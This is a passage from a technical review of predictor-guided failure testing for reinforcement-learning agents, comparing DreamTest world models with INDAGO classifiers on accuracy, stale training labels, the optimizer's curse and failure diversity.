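During training, the model receives the true observation at every step. In an imagined episode it has only its own predictions, and small errors can build up. The last two terms of the loss, L_KL and L_overshoot, are meant to prepare the model for this. At each step, the model forms one distribution for z using the observation and another from memory alone. L_KL penalises the difference between them, so the model learns to predict z without the observation. L_overshoot does the same after several steps without observations. After tuning, Xu and colleagues used 12 such steps for Humanoid and 5 for DonkeyCar, and left this term out for Parking.

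### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar configurations

Xu and colleagues gave every model the same data and 60 tuning trials. They tested each on held-out configurations from the log, using fresh outcomes from the finished agent, and on five sets of less familiar configurations. The table shows the AUPRC of DreamTest, the INDAGO-type classifier and the best of the other configuration-only models.

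| Test configurations | DreamTest | Classifier | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, held out | 0.120 | 0.061 | 0.049 (polynomial) |
| Humanoid, held out | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.177 (polynomial) |
| DonkeyCar, held out | 0.422 | 0.235 | 0.304 (polynomial) |
| Parking, goal slots not in the training data | 0.067 | 0.039 | 0.058 (radial-basis) |
| Parking, starts outside the usual range | 0.203 | 0.066 | 0.083 (polynomial) |
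| Humanoid, 20% most unusual torso heights | 0.298 | 0.221 | 0.231 (polynomial) |
| Humanoid, 5% most unusual torso heights | 0.327 | 0.230 | 0.303 (polynomial) |
| DonkeyCar, 20% of roads with the most curvature | 0.475 | 0.299 | 0.329 (polynomial) |

DreamTest had the highest average in every row. On the held-out configurations it was 97% better than its strongest rival on Parking, 39% better on DonkeyCar and 12% better on Humanoid. The Humanoid lead over the polynomial model isn't statistically significant, and neither are the leads on the new goal slots and the 5% most unusual torso heights.

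The Parking figures are based on few failures. A fifth of the log is about 1,020 configurations, and at a failure rate of 1.4%, only about 14 of them fail. All ten data splits also come from a single agent's log.

DreamTest's higher scores in the last rows probably reflect more failures on sharper bends rather than better accuracy, because AUPRC rises with the failure rate. AUROC doesn't, and it fell from 0.83 on ordinary roads to 0.75 on those with the most curvature. In Parking, it fell from 0.82 to 0.63 with new goal slots. The classifier scored 0.43 there, worse than guessing, so a tester working on a newly opened part of a parking lot would do better to pick layouts at random than to use it.

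The Humanoid and DonkeyCar sets are also only moderately unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues chose the Humanoid poses from the extremes of an ordinary random pool, so the training log probably contains some similar poses. The Parking sets, which have new slots and start positions, test more strictly whether a predictor can handle unfamiliar situations.

Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five models, none of which used gradient-boosted trees. In Ramai's experiments, gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) raised the AUROC on Parking from 0.69 to 0.82. On the recorded outcomes of a different Parking log, DreamTest reached 0.83 and the INDAGO-type classifier 0.65. The logs are too different for a direct comparison, but XGBoost may well be a stronger baseline than any of the five models, and it is much simpler than a world model.

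### Novel failures per 50 tests

To see whether better predictions help find more failures, Xu and colleagues combined every predictor with ranking and the seeded genetic algorithm. The seeded hill climber needs the gradient of the score, so they used it only with DreamTest and the classifier. Each combination proposed 50 tests, and the researchers ran the agent once on each test. They counted only novel failures, meaning confirmed failures that weren't already in the training log.

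Each predictor was tried as a single model and as an ensemble, which averages the scores of ten separately trained copies. The table gives the best combination in each case.

| Task | DreamTest ensemble | Best rival ensemble | Single DreamTest | Best single rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 (hill climbing) | 11.2 (classifier, genetic) | 10.2 (hill climbing) | 5.4 (classifier, genetic) |
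| Humanoid | 21.5 (ranking) | 17.6 (classifier, hill climbing) | 12.7 (ranking) | 11.7 (polynomial, ranking) |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 (ranking) | 6.8 (radial-basis, ranking) | 7.7 (ranking) | 6.3 (polynomial, ranking) |

The best DreamTest ensembles found 29%, 22% and 79% more novel failures than the best rival ensembles. The gains on Parking and DonkeyCar are statistically significant, but the one on Humanoid is not (p = 0.10). For single models on Humanoid, the paper's text reports 10.8 failures for the best rival, but its table shows 11.7 for the polynomial model with ranking, which leaves DreamTest ahead by only one failure.

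Training ten copies of an ordinary classifier helped about as much as switching to a world model. The ensemble found more novel failures than a single DreamTest model on both Parking and Humanoid. A tester who already uses INDAGO could therefore start by training the same small network ten times. Averaging the networks' predictions probably helps a search because all ten are unlikely to make the same mistake about a configuration.

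The choice of search algorithm also had a large effect, and no algorithm was best on all three tasks. On Parking, the DreamTest ensemble found 14.5 novel failures with hill climbing, 10.1 with the genetic algorithm and 6.6 with ranking. On Humanoid the three were about equal. On DonkeyCar, ranking found 12.2, while hill climbing found 4.7 and the genetic algorithm 3.8, because both used many of their tests on failures already in the log. A tester who chose the wrong algorithm could miss more novel failures than DreamTest adds. On Parking, for example, ten classifiers with the genetic algorithm found far more novel failures than ten world models with ranking.

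Methods that run every candidate in the simulator did much worse with the same 50 runs. Random testing and MDPFuzz, which mutates starting situations, each found fewer than one novel failure on Parking and DonkeyCar and at most four on Humanoid. INDAGO-Nexus, by Bartlett and colleagues, searches for varied as well as likely failures and found 5.7 on Parking. Xu and colleagues list it among the methods without a predictor, but it uses INDAGO's classifier.

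### What the imagined steps contribute

Unlike INDAGO's classifier, DreamTest learns from every step of the log and imagines an episode before giving a score. To separate the effects of these two differences, Xu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the world model's internal encoding of each configuration. This classifier benefits from the detailed log but doesn't use imagined episodes. They also shortened the imagined episodes and tried other scoring rules. The results below are AUPRCs on outcomes recorded during training, so they differ slightly from those above.

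| Version | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| No imagined episode | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| Half the maximum length | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| A quarter of the maximum length | 0.051 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| One imagined episode instead of several | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Average failure prediction over all steps | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.155 |
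| Highest failure prediction at any step | 0.039 | 0.191 | 0.217 |
| Failure prediction at the last step | 0.062 | 0.178 | 0.150 |
| INDAGO-type classifier | 0.074 | 0.153 | 0.213 |

DreamTest needed the imagined episode on DonkeyCar, and did worse than the ordinary classifier without it. On Parking, the version without imagined episodes already achieved more than half of the gain over the classifier, so much of the benefit there came from learning a better encoding of the layout. On Humanoid, imagining the episode made no significant difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the robot's initial pose and velocities largely determine whether it will fall, whereas whether a car fails depends on many later decisions.

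Cutting the imagined episode short reduced accuracy on every task. This is partly because the model learns to predict failure only from final states, so it has little training in predicting failure from the kind of state found halfway through. On Humanoid, where 93% of episodes run to the time limit, the half-length version did much worse than the version that imagined nothing.

Taking the highest failure prediction was especially harmful on Parking. A car has to pass close to others to reach its slot, so even successful episodes may contain a moment that looks like a crash, as in the three-step example.

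### How realistic the imagined episodes are

Xu and colleagues also compared imagined episodes with real ones. The predicted actions explained 82% of the variation in the agent's actions on Parking, 79% on Humanoid and 64% on DonkeyCar, where the agent steers from camera images.

The imagined states were less accurate. After 30 steps, the typical error on Parking was 0.62 in standardised units, compared with 0.91 for a forecast that uses the average training episode. On the other two tasks the model was only slightly more accurate than that forecast, with errors of 0.48 against 0.53 on Humanoid and 0.55 against 0.60 on DonkeyCar. Thirty steps is only a tenth of a full Humanoid episode.

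The model was better at predicting how long episodes last. The rank correlation between imagined and real lengths was 0.74 on Parking and 0.82 on DonkeyCar. It was only 0.23 on Humanoid, but most episodes there have the same length, so there is little variation to predict.

Imagined episodes helped most on DonkeyCar, even though the imagined states there were hardly better than an average. This is possible because the search needs only an ordering of the candidates. If the model correctly predicts that one road will end an episode early and another won't, it can rank the first road as riskier even if it puts the car in the wrong place on both. Sometimes an imagined car keeps driving past the point where the real one left the road. This lowers the scores of dangerous roads, but they can still rank above the safe ones.

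A tester therefore shouldn't treat an imagined episode as an explanation of how the agent will fail. For now, the recording of the validation run is a better guide to what went wrong. Xu and colleagues hope to turn imagined episodes into readable failure reports, but that would require much more accurate predicted states than ranking does.

### Training and search time

One world model took about 20 minutes to train on Parking or Humanoid and about an hour on DonkeyCar, compared with less than ten minutes for the classifier. Training an ensemble of ten world models one after another therefore takes over three hours on Parking or Humanoid and about ten hours on DonkeyCar, but the tester has to do this only once per agent.

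Scoring is fast by comparison. The ensemble ranks 3,000 configurations in about 30 seconds. The genetic algorithm and the hill climber can use up to 5,000 scores for each proposed test. A batch of 50 tests could therefore need up to 250,000 scores, which would take the ensemble about 42 minutes.

A batch, including the 50 simulator runs, took 2 to 30 minutes with ranking and 25 minutes to 2 hours with the genetic algorithm. Hill climbing took 30 to 60 minutes on Parking and Humanoid, but 30 to 40 hours on DonkeyCar with either DreamTest or the classifier, because of the trouble with invalid roads. Ranking also found more novel failures on DonkeyCar, so it took just over two minutes per novel failure, compared with more than six hours for hill climbing.

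Whether a world model is worth training depends mainly on how long each simulator run takes. On DonkeyCar, the best competing ensemble would need about 90 tests to find the 12.2 novel failures that DreamTest found in 50, assuming it kept finding them at the same rate. At 30 seconds per run, avoiding those 40 extra runs saves about 20 minutes per batch, so DreamTest would need around 30 batches to make up for ten hours of training. At the 320 seconds per run that Sorokin and colleagues measured in BeamNG, avoiding the same number of runs would save about three and a half hours per batch, so three batches would be enough.

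Xu and colleagues consider DreamTest especially valuable for tests on real cars and robots, but have tried it only in simulators. For a quick first check in simulation, the choice of predictor matters less. The DreamTest searches found their first confirmed failure after a median of 1.5 to 12.5 runs, depending on the task and search algorithm. On DonkeyCar with ranking, DreamTest needed 2 runs and the classifier 6.5, a difference of just over two minutes.

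## How wrong predictions mislead the search

All of these predictors learn from the training log, which records what earlier versions of the agent did. The agent kept learning afterwards, so it may now pass a configuration it once failed, or fail one it once passed. Xu and colleagues call the outcomes in the log "historical labels" and the finished agent's outcomes on the same configurations "fresh labels". A historical label is "stale" if it no longer holds because the agent has changed.

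### How many recorded failures no longer occur

Xu and colleagues re-ran about 89% of the configurations in each of their three logs. The outcome changed for 91 of 4,547 configurations in Parking (2%), 845 of 10,658 in Humanoid (8%) and 518 of 5,162 in DonkeyCar (10%).

These shares look small because most episodes are passes that remain passes. Among the failures, which matter most for training a predictor, the changes are much more common. In Parking, 2.6% of the recorded episodes are failures, or about 118 of the 4,547. The finished agent passed 71 of those 118. The same calculation for the other tasks gives:

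| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures that were re-run | 118 | 743 | 592 |
| Of these, now pass | 71 (60%) | 439 (59%) | 227 (38%) |
| Recorded passes that now fail | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| All failures of the finished agent | 67 | 710 | 656 |
| Of these, recorded as passes | 30% | 57% | 44% |

Even a predictor that reproduced the log perfectly would make many mistakes about the finished agent. In Humanoid, 59% of its predicted failures would be false alarms, and it would miss 57% of the real failures.

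The old labels are still informative. In Parking, the finished agent failed on 40% of the recorded failures but only 0.5% of the recorded passes. The figures are 41% and 4% for Humanoid, and 62% and 6% for DonkeyCar.

### Improvement, chance and exploration noise

The Humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators are non-deterministic, so a configuration's outcome can change even when the agent hasn't. If a configuration fails with fixed probability q, a failure followed by a pass has probability q(1 − q), and so does a pass followed by a failure. Chance alone should therefore produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other.

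In Humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures. With 845 changes, chance would typically produce a difference of about 29, and the actual difference is 33. So these results are what we would expect if the agent hadn't changed. Many poses probably make the robot fall only occasionally, and some of them were recorded as failures just because one such fall happened during training. However, the numbers would look the same if the agent had improved on some poses and got worse on as many others.

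In Parking, 71 failures became passes and 20 passes became failures, an imbalance that chance can't explain. In DonkeyCar the imbalance is in the opposite direction, with 227 failures becoming passes and 291 passes becoming failures. This is also more than chance would normally produce, so the finished DonkeyCar agent seems to be slightly less reliable than the versions in the log.

Another possible cause, even in a deterministic simulator, is exploration noise, the random actions the agent takes during training. In Uesato and colleagues' driving task, the failure rate roughly halved when the agent always took its most likely action instead of drawing one at random. The 71 Parking failures that disappeared may therefore include many the agent would have avoided without the noise.

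A tester could separate these causes by running the finished agent ten times on each recorded failure. If it fails in some runs, the outcome depends on chance. If it always passes, the tester can load the version of the agent that originally failed and run it repeatedly without noise. If that version still fails, later training fixed the problem, and if it passes, the noise probably caused the original failure. Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so their data aren't enough to separate the causes.

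Recording the noise level during training takes less compute. Uesato and colleagues replayed old humanoid failures starting with those of the least noisy agents, and this worked slightly better than ordering them by date alone.

### What stale labels cost a search

Stale labels do little harm to the predictor itself. DreamTest's AUROC fell only from 0.832 to 0.817 in Parking when Xu and colleagues replaced the historical labels in the test set with fresh ones, and hardly changed in the other two tasks. A likely reason is that the predictor learns from thousands of episodes, so a wrong label has little influence if similar configurations have correct ones.

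Failure seeds are more vulnerable because each one depends on a single label. In Parking, about 60% of seeds would start the search from a layout that the agent now passes. A tester can avoid this by re-running the recorded failures first. For DonkeyCar, this would take about five hours at 30 seconds per run, compared with 43 hours for all 5,162 configurations.

Re-running only the failures misses the recorded passes that now fail, which make up 44% of the finished agent's failures in DonkeyCar. The tester could find some of them by also re-running a random sample of the passes. A sample of 500 would contain about 32 failures in DonkeyCar and 20 in Humanoid, but only two in Parking.

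### Why a search favours overestimates

Even a predictor trained on fresh labels would make errors, and a search is especially likely to find configurations whose risk the predictor overestimates. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WingBench*, explain this with a simple model that goes back to Smith and Winkler, who named the effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Each candidate's score is its true value plus an error. Even if the errors average zero over all candidates, the highest-scoring candidate probably has a positive error, because a positive error raises a candidate's score. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) relates this to auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize most.

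Suppose that n candidates are equally risky and that their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The winner is then the candidate with the largest error, M. For any t > 0,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ n · e^(t²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of n positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln n)/σ, which gives

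E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln n)

Xu and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 scores per proposed test. With n = 5,000 and σ = 0.1, the bound is 0.41 and the exact value is about 0.37, so a layout on which the agent fails 5% of the time could easily win with a score above 0.4. With ten times as many candidates, the bound rises only to 0.47.

Real candidates also differ in how risky they are, so a high score is usually part real risk and part error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the error part. If h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences, σₛ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers, then

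expected overestimate of the winner = (1 − h²) σₛ κ

Suppose the real risks and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, ignoring that probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Then h² = 0.5, σₛ = 0.14 and, for 5,000 candidates, κ = 3.68. The winner scores 0.52 above the average, of which 0.26 is real and 0.26 is error. A perfect predictor would have found a candidate 0.37 above the average, so the imperfect one achieves about 70% of the possible gain. A predictor can therefore greatly overestimate the risk of its top candidates and still be useful for finding failures.

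### False peaks and unfamiliar configurations

A real predictor's errors are correlated. A small neural network computes a fairly smooth function, so if it overestimates the risk of one layout, it probably overestimates the risk of similar layouts too. Ranking 5,000 random layouts is therefore safer than the bound implies, because the predictor makes far fewer than 5,000 independent errors on them.

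Correlated errors are more dangerous than independent ones for hill climbing and genetic algorithms because only correlated errors create a slope that the search can follow. If the predictor scores a group of similar layouts too high, the search can climb step by step to a false peak, and several searches may end on the same one.

Errors also tend to be larger where the predictor has few examples to learn from. This is a central problem in offline model-based optimisation, where engineers search for good designs using only an existing dataset. In their review, *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025) warn that optimisers exploit a model's inaccuracies outside its training data.

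A model with high average accuracy can still mislead the search. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where the task is to choose a treatment level between 0 and 1. If the best level is 0.98, the optimiser chooses 1 because the model predicts 99% of the best possible outcome there, but the true outcome is zero. The model meets the usual standards for accuracy and calibration, and the data come from randomly assigned treatments. Its predictions are badly wrong only in a narrow range of levels, but the optimiser chooses a level in that range.

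A valid configuration can be very different from anything in the log, although Biagiola and Tonella argue that INDAGO stays within the training distribution because its configurations obey the same validity rules as those used in training. A Humanoid pose has 47 values, each within 0.03 of the reference. A random pose is typically about 0.12 from the reference, while a pose with every value at its limit is 0.21 away. The squared distance of that extreme pose is about 15 standard deviations above the average, so a log of 7,000 random poses contains nothing close to it. A hill climber that keeps pushing values towards their limits moves into this unfamiliar region.

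Yang and colleagues measured how well failure predictions stay accurate on optimised candidates. In their benchmark, a program designs aircraft wings using a fast learned model of lift and drag, then checks them in a slow airflow simulator, which sometimes can't produce a valid result. They trained classifiers to predict these failures. The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.71 on ordinary designs, and between 0.41 and 0.75 on 3,840 wings proposed by optimisers. For the optimised wings in the hardest of the three tasks, no classifier did meaningfully better than guessing.

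On that task, one method tested the 32 wings with the best predicted performance. In ten repetitions, the simulator didn't produce a valid result for any of the 320 wings. The learned model had been trained only on successful simulations, so it had no examples of failed ones.

This experiment optimised wings for efficiency rather than for high failure scores, so it doesn't show a search exploiting a failure classifier. The evidence for failure predictors is mixed. Larger batches improved the results of Uesato and colleagues every time, but on Parking the seeded hill climber found 13 failures per 100 tests, while replaying old failures found 31.

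### Calibration and ordering

A predictor is calibrated if configurations with a score of 0.3 fail 30% of the time. A search uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't need a calibrated predictor. A predictor that gave every Parking layout a score of 0.014, the overall failure rate, would be perfectly calibrated but useless to a search.

Calibration matters when the tester uses the predicted failure probability itself, for example to decide whether a test is worth running on a real robot. The top scores then also need a correction for the optimizer's curse, because a predictor that is calibrated over all configurations may still be miscalibrated on the ones it scores highest.

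Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that only a model's ranking of candidates matters when choosing among them. The model's choice is within ε of the best candidate in every possible batch if and only if the model never ranks two candidates in the wrong order when their true values differ by more than ε. No real failure predictor meets this strict condition, but a search can tolerate many ranking errors among the safe configurations because it never runs them.

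A predictor's accuracy on a standard test set is a poor guide to its accuracy on the candidates it ranks highest. Ma and Zhao used the same training procedure for two linear models that predict the performance of machine-learning classifiers with different settings. One model substantially overestimated 24.7% of random candidates and the other 25.2%. When each model selected the candidate it scored highest out of 1,000, the first never overestimated its selection and the second always did.

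Rare errors can have the same effect. If a predictor badly overestimates one candidate in 1,000, a random check of 300 candidates has a 74% chance of including no overestimated ones. Yet up to 63% of batches of 1,000 contain at least one, and in the worst case the search always selects an overestimated candidate from those batches.

Ma and Zhao therefore recommend checking the candidates that the model selects. In failure testing, the validation runs already do this. If the agent fails 12 of 50 proposed tests, the tester knows that about a quarter of the search's proposals are correct, whatever scores the predictor gave them.

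### From 62% precision to four failures in 100

A classifier's test-set results can differ widely from its results in a search. On held-out episodes, 62% of the failures predicted by INDAGO's Humanoid classifier were real. When Biagiola and Tonella used it in a search, the best versions of the search confirmed only three or four failures per 100 tests.

The most important reason is probably that failures were much more common in the test set. Biagiola and Tonella don't give the share, but we can estimate it from the length of training. The agent trained for 1.5 million time steps over 6,965 episodes, an average of 215 steps per episode. An episode without a fall lasts 300 steps, so at least 28% of the episodes must have ended in a fall. Only 270 falls came after the first 30% of the log, so the share can't be above 34%. The test set leaves out the first 5% of the log, so falls should make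 up between 24% and 30% of its episodes.

The classifier had a precision of 62% and a recall of 48%, so it must have flagged 48% of the failures and between 10% and 13% of the passes. The finished agent failed on about one random pose in 100. At those rates, the classifier would flag 48 of the 100 failures in 10,000 poses, along with 940 to 1,270 of the 9,900 passes. Its precision would be only 4% to 5%, close to what the searches achieved.

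This assumes that the classifier separates failures from passes equally well for the finished agent. That is optimistic, because replaying the old Humanoid failures worked no better than random testing. But a search runs only the highest-scoring poses, which should be riskier than the average flagged pose.

The stricter definition of failure in the search experiment also widens the gap. One fall is enough for a pose to count as a failure in the test set, but the search requires more than five falls in ten runs. A pose that makes the robot fall 20% of the time therefore has a 20% chance of counting as a failure in the test set and only a 0.6% chance in the search.

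Xu and colleagues, who ran each test once, found 10.8 novel failures in 50 Humanoid tests with a single classifier and hill climbing. That rate of 22% is far higher than Biagiola and Tonella's 3% or 4%, but Xu and colleagues' agent already failed more often, on 6.6% of the logged poses. In both studies, the best searches with a single classifier found about three or four times as many failures as random testing, so the predictors may have helped about equally.

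Choosing the best of 36 classifier settings on the same test set probably inflated the 62% precision as well. The classifier flagged roughly 130 test episodes, so the standard error of its precision is about four percentage points. If all 36 settings were equally good, the best one would appear about nine points more precise than it is, or less if their errors are correlated. This inflation explains little of the gap.

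Over-optimisation doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Ranking ordinary random poses with the same classifier confirmed only one failure per 100 tests, fewer than most of the searches.

A tester could check these explanations by running the finished agent on the test set's 660 or so poses. At 2.5 seconds per episode, running each pose once would take less than half an hour, and running each ten times would take under five hours.

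### Reducing false alarms

Averaging several predictors reduces the errors they don't share. If ten predictors had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the bound for 5,000 candidates would fall from 0.41 to 0.13. In practice the predictors are trained on the same log and share some of their errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the bound would fall only to 0.31.

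Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With ranking on Humanoid, an ensemble of ten classifiers found 14.3 novel failures per 50 tests, compared with 11.6 for a single classifier. The polynomial model gained almost nothing from ensembling. With the genetic algorithm on Parking, it found 1.4 novel failures as a single model and 1.5 as an ensemble. Its results don't depend on the random seed, so copies trained on the same data make the same mistakes.

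Another remedy is to keep the search close to the training data. The tester can limit how far the search may move from a recorded configuration, or subtract a penalty from the predicted score that grows with the distance. One of the AI agents in Yang and colleagues' experiments devised such a penalty. Its first wing was predicted to score 32.76 and scored 32.06 in the simulator. After more optimisation, its second wing was predicted to score 35.70 but scored only 33.15, so the overestimate grew from 0.7 to 2.6. The agent then subtracted about five points per unit of distance from the nearest known wing, and its next two wings both scored 33.40 in the simulator. Yang and colleagues call this weak evidence, since the agent based the correction on just two results.

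In failure testing, a search that stays close to known failures can end up repeating them. When Xu and colleagues used the DreamTest ensemble in a seeded genetic search on DonkeyCar, an average of 36.8 of the 50 proposed tests failed. That is excellent precision, but 33.0 of those 36.8 were exact copies of failures in the log.

A tester can also train the predictor to be cautious, for example by making it predict a value that the true value should exceed 80% of the time. Ma and Zhao found this unreliable. Of two models trained with the same cautious method, one performed well, but the other substantially overestimated 30% of its choices from batches of 100.

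### Failures that the search never reaches

Validation runs expose false alarms but not missed failures, so the tester can use a search's own results to measure its precision but not its recall. If the predictor gives a dangerous kind of layout a low score, the search never proposes it and the agent never runs there.

Recall can be low even when a search looks successful. Xu and colleagues drew 3,000 random Parking layouts for their ranking experiment. At a failure rate of 1% to 1.4%, the agent would fail on roughly 30 to 42 of them. A perfect predictor could have ranked all of these among the 50 layouts to run. The DreamTest ensemble, the best predictor in that comparison, found 6.6 novel failures on average, so it probably missed about four-fifths of the failures.

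Some of these failures may have ranked just below the top 50, and running more tests would find them. Failures of a kind that never occurred during training are harder to find. Suppose the agent learned to reverse into a slot only near the end of training and sometimes hits a post while doing so. The log would contain thousands of safe episodes in similar layouts, from earlier versions of the agent that always parked forwards. Every predictor in an ensemble would learn from those episodes, so they could all give a low score to a layout where the agent now hits the post.

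The remedies for false alarms can make missed failures more common. Keeping the search near the training data excludes unfamiliar configurations, and lowering the scores of uncertain candidates makes the tester less likely to run them. To find missed failures, the tester has to run some of these unfamiliar or uncertain candidates. Three of Yang and colleagues' optimisers add a bonus for candidates whose results are hard to predict, which directs some simulator runs to places where the model may be wrong. A tester could divide the simulator runs between cautious and uncertain choices.

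A bonus for uncertainty doesn't help when the predictor is confidently wrong, as in the reversing example. The simplest protection is to use some runs to test configurations chosen at random, regardless of their scores. Suppose the agent always fails on a kind of layout that makes up 2% of the total, and the tester reserves five runs in each batch of 50 for random tests. The random tests in one batch have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but after 30 batches the chance is 95%. These runs can also help estimate the overall failure rate.

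Random runs are unlikely to include very rare failures. If one in 10,000 layouts were dangerous, the 150 random runs would have only a 1.5% chance of including a dangerous one.

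## Finding different failures instead of the same one repeatedly

A search that returns 42 failing roads may have found 42 different weaknesses or the same weakness 42 times, and the failure count is the same in both cases. Near-copies also waste simulator runs, because a developer learns little from seeing the car leave the road at almost the same bend again.

### Why a single score produces near-copies

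All of INDAGO's searches maximise the same function, so 100 searches would return 100 copies of one test if they all reached the highest peak. The tests differ only because many searches stop at lower peaks.

The genetic algorithm is more likely than the hill climber to find the same failure repeatedly. Suppose the log contains 200 failure seeds and each genetic search starts from a random 50 of them. About 77% of the searches then start with at least one of the five top-scoring seeds, and selection soon fills the population with their descendants. A hill climber starts from a single seed, which is one of the top five only 2.5% of the time, and usually climbs to a nearby peak.

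Biagiola and Tonella give two other reasons why seeded searches can find varied failures. They explore the areas around many different seeds, and the seeds come from different versions of the agent, which had different weaknesses.

### Measuring variety

To measure variety, Biagiola and Tonella pool the failures from every method on a task and group them with k-means. This algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

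Clustering the configurations measures how varied the tests are (input diversity), and clustering the trajectories measures how varied the agent's behaviour is (output diversity). A trajectory lists, for every step, the car's position in Parking and DonkeyCar or the robot's height in Humanoid. Shorter trajectories are padded with zeros at the end because k-means requires lists of equal length.

They choose the number of clusters, k, with the silhouette score. A point's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. It is close to 1 when clusters are well separated. They start with two clusters and accept a larger number only if the score is at least 20% higher than the best so far.

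Coverage is the share of the k clusters that contain at least one of a method's failures. Normalised entropy describes how evenly the failures are spread:

H = −(Σ ηᵢ log₂ ηᵢ) / log₂ k

Here ηᵢ is the share of the method's failures in cluster i. Entropy is 0 if all the failures are in one cluster and 1 if every cluster has the same number. The table compares three imaginary searches on a task with eight clusters.

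| Search | Failures in each cluster | Total | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 12.5% | 0% |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 62.5% | 77% |
| C | 36, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 62.5% | 22% |

Search B found a quarter as many failures as Search A but five times as many kinds. Search C found the same five kinds as B, and its entropy is much lower only because it also found many more failures of one kind. Coverage therefore better measures how many kinds of failure a search found, while low entropy is a sign that the search used much of its budget on repeats.

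A simpler safeguard is to count only novel failures, as Xu and colleagues do. They treat two configurations as the same if every number matches after rounding to four decimal places. This removes exact replays but not near-copies. Turning the car in a known failing layout by 0.0001 of a full circle, or 0.036 degrees, makes the failure count as novel. The rule also compares tests with the log but not with each other, so two identical new failures would count twice. Xu and colleagues therefore also cluster the novel failures by trajectory.

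### How varied INDAGO's failures were

The table shows the results for ranking and for INDAGO's two searches with failure seeds and saliency.

| Task | Method | Input coverage | Input entropy | Output coverage | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Ranking | 50% | 0% | 41% | 23% |
| Parking | Hill climbing | 100% | 93% | 66% | 59% |
| Parking | Genetic | 55% | 2% | 52% | 29% |
| Humanoid | Ranking | 15% | 13% | 25% | 0% |
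| Humanoid | Hill climbing | 57% | 56% | 80% | 54% |
| Humanoid | Genetic | 38% | 25% | 75% | 44% |
| DonkeyCar | Ranking | 80% | 55% | 75% | 38% |
| DonkeyCar | Hill climbing | 100% | 84% | 100% | 87% |
| DonkeyCar | Genetic | 100% | 98% | 70% | 13% |

On DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm found 42 failures per 100 tests and the hill climber found 11, but the genetic algorithm's output entropy was only 13%. Its roads varied widely, yet the car behaved in nearly the same way on most of them, so a tester who looked only at the roads would have thought the failures were diverse.

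Biagiola and Tonella report that the hill climber's failures were 78% more diverse in their inputs and 74% more diverse in the agent's behaviour than the failures found by ranking. These figures match the relative increases in average coverage, from 48% to 86% for inputs and from 47% to 82% for trajectories. Part of the gain comes from the hill climber finding more failures. On Humanoid, ranking found about one failure per run, and one failure can't cover more than one cluster.

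Parking allows a fairer comparison because both methods found 13 failures there. The hill climber covered twice as many input clusters, and its trajectories were spread significantly more evenly. Its lead in output coverage was not significant.

They also describe the hill climber's failures as 60% more diverse than the genetic algorithm's in inputs and 80% more diverse in behaviour. These figures appear to average the gains in coverage and entropy. The coverage gains are 33% for inputs and 25% for behaviour. The entropy gains are larger, at 87% and 132%, partly because entropy penalises the genetic algorithm's many repeated failures. The hill climber still looks like the better choice for testers who want variety, but by a smaller margin than the headline figures suggest.

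Biagiola and Tonella also tested whether a search finds different failures from those a tester could get by replaying the log. They clustered the failures from both methods and calculated each cluster's Gini purity. If a share p of a cluster's failures comes from one method, its purity is p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% for an even mix and 100% if all the failures come from the same method. The average purity was 68% for hill climbing and 81% for the genetic algorithm, and they concluded that replay and search are highly complementary.

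But purity also rises when one method finds more failures than the other. On Parking, replay found 31 failures and the hill climber found 13, so a random mixture would have a purity of about 58%. The measured purity for configurations was 60%. On DonkeyCar, a random mixture would have a purity of 50%, and the measured purity was 54%. In these two tasks, the hill climber seems to have found much the same kinds of configuration as replay. The genetic algorithm's Parking failures were different, with a purity of 82% where a random mixture would give 50%.

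### INDAGO-Nexus: searching for risk and variety together

In INDAGO, variety is a by-product of where the searches start and stop. Bartlett and colleagues made it a goal of the search in INDAGO-Nexus, which gives each candidate two scores, the failure score from INDAGO's original classifier and the candidate's distance from an archive of already chosen tests. The tool has to measure distance between configurations because the agent hasn't run yet, so there are no trajectories.

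They tried two distance measures. One is the average straight-line distance to the archived tests. The other compresses each configuration into a few numbers with principal component analysis, then takes the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

With two scores there is usually no single best candidate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. Suppose a population contains these four layouts:

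| Layout | Failure score | Distance from archive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.90 | 4 |
| C | 0.50 | 5 |
| D | 0.80 | 3 |

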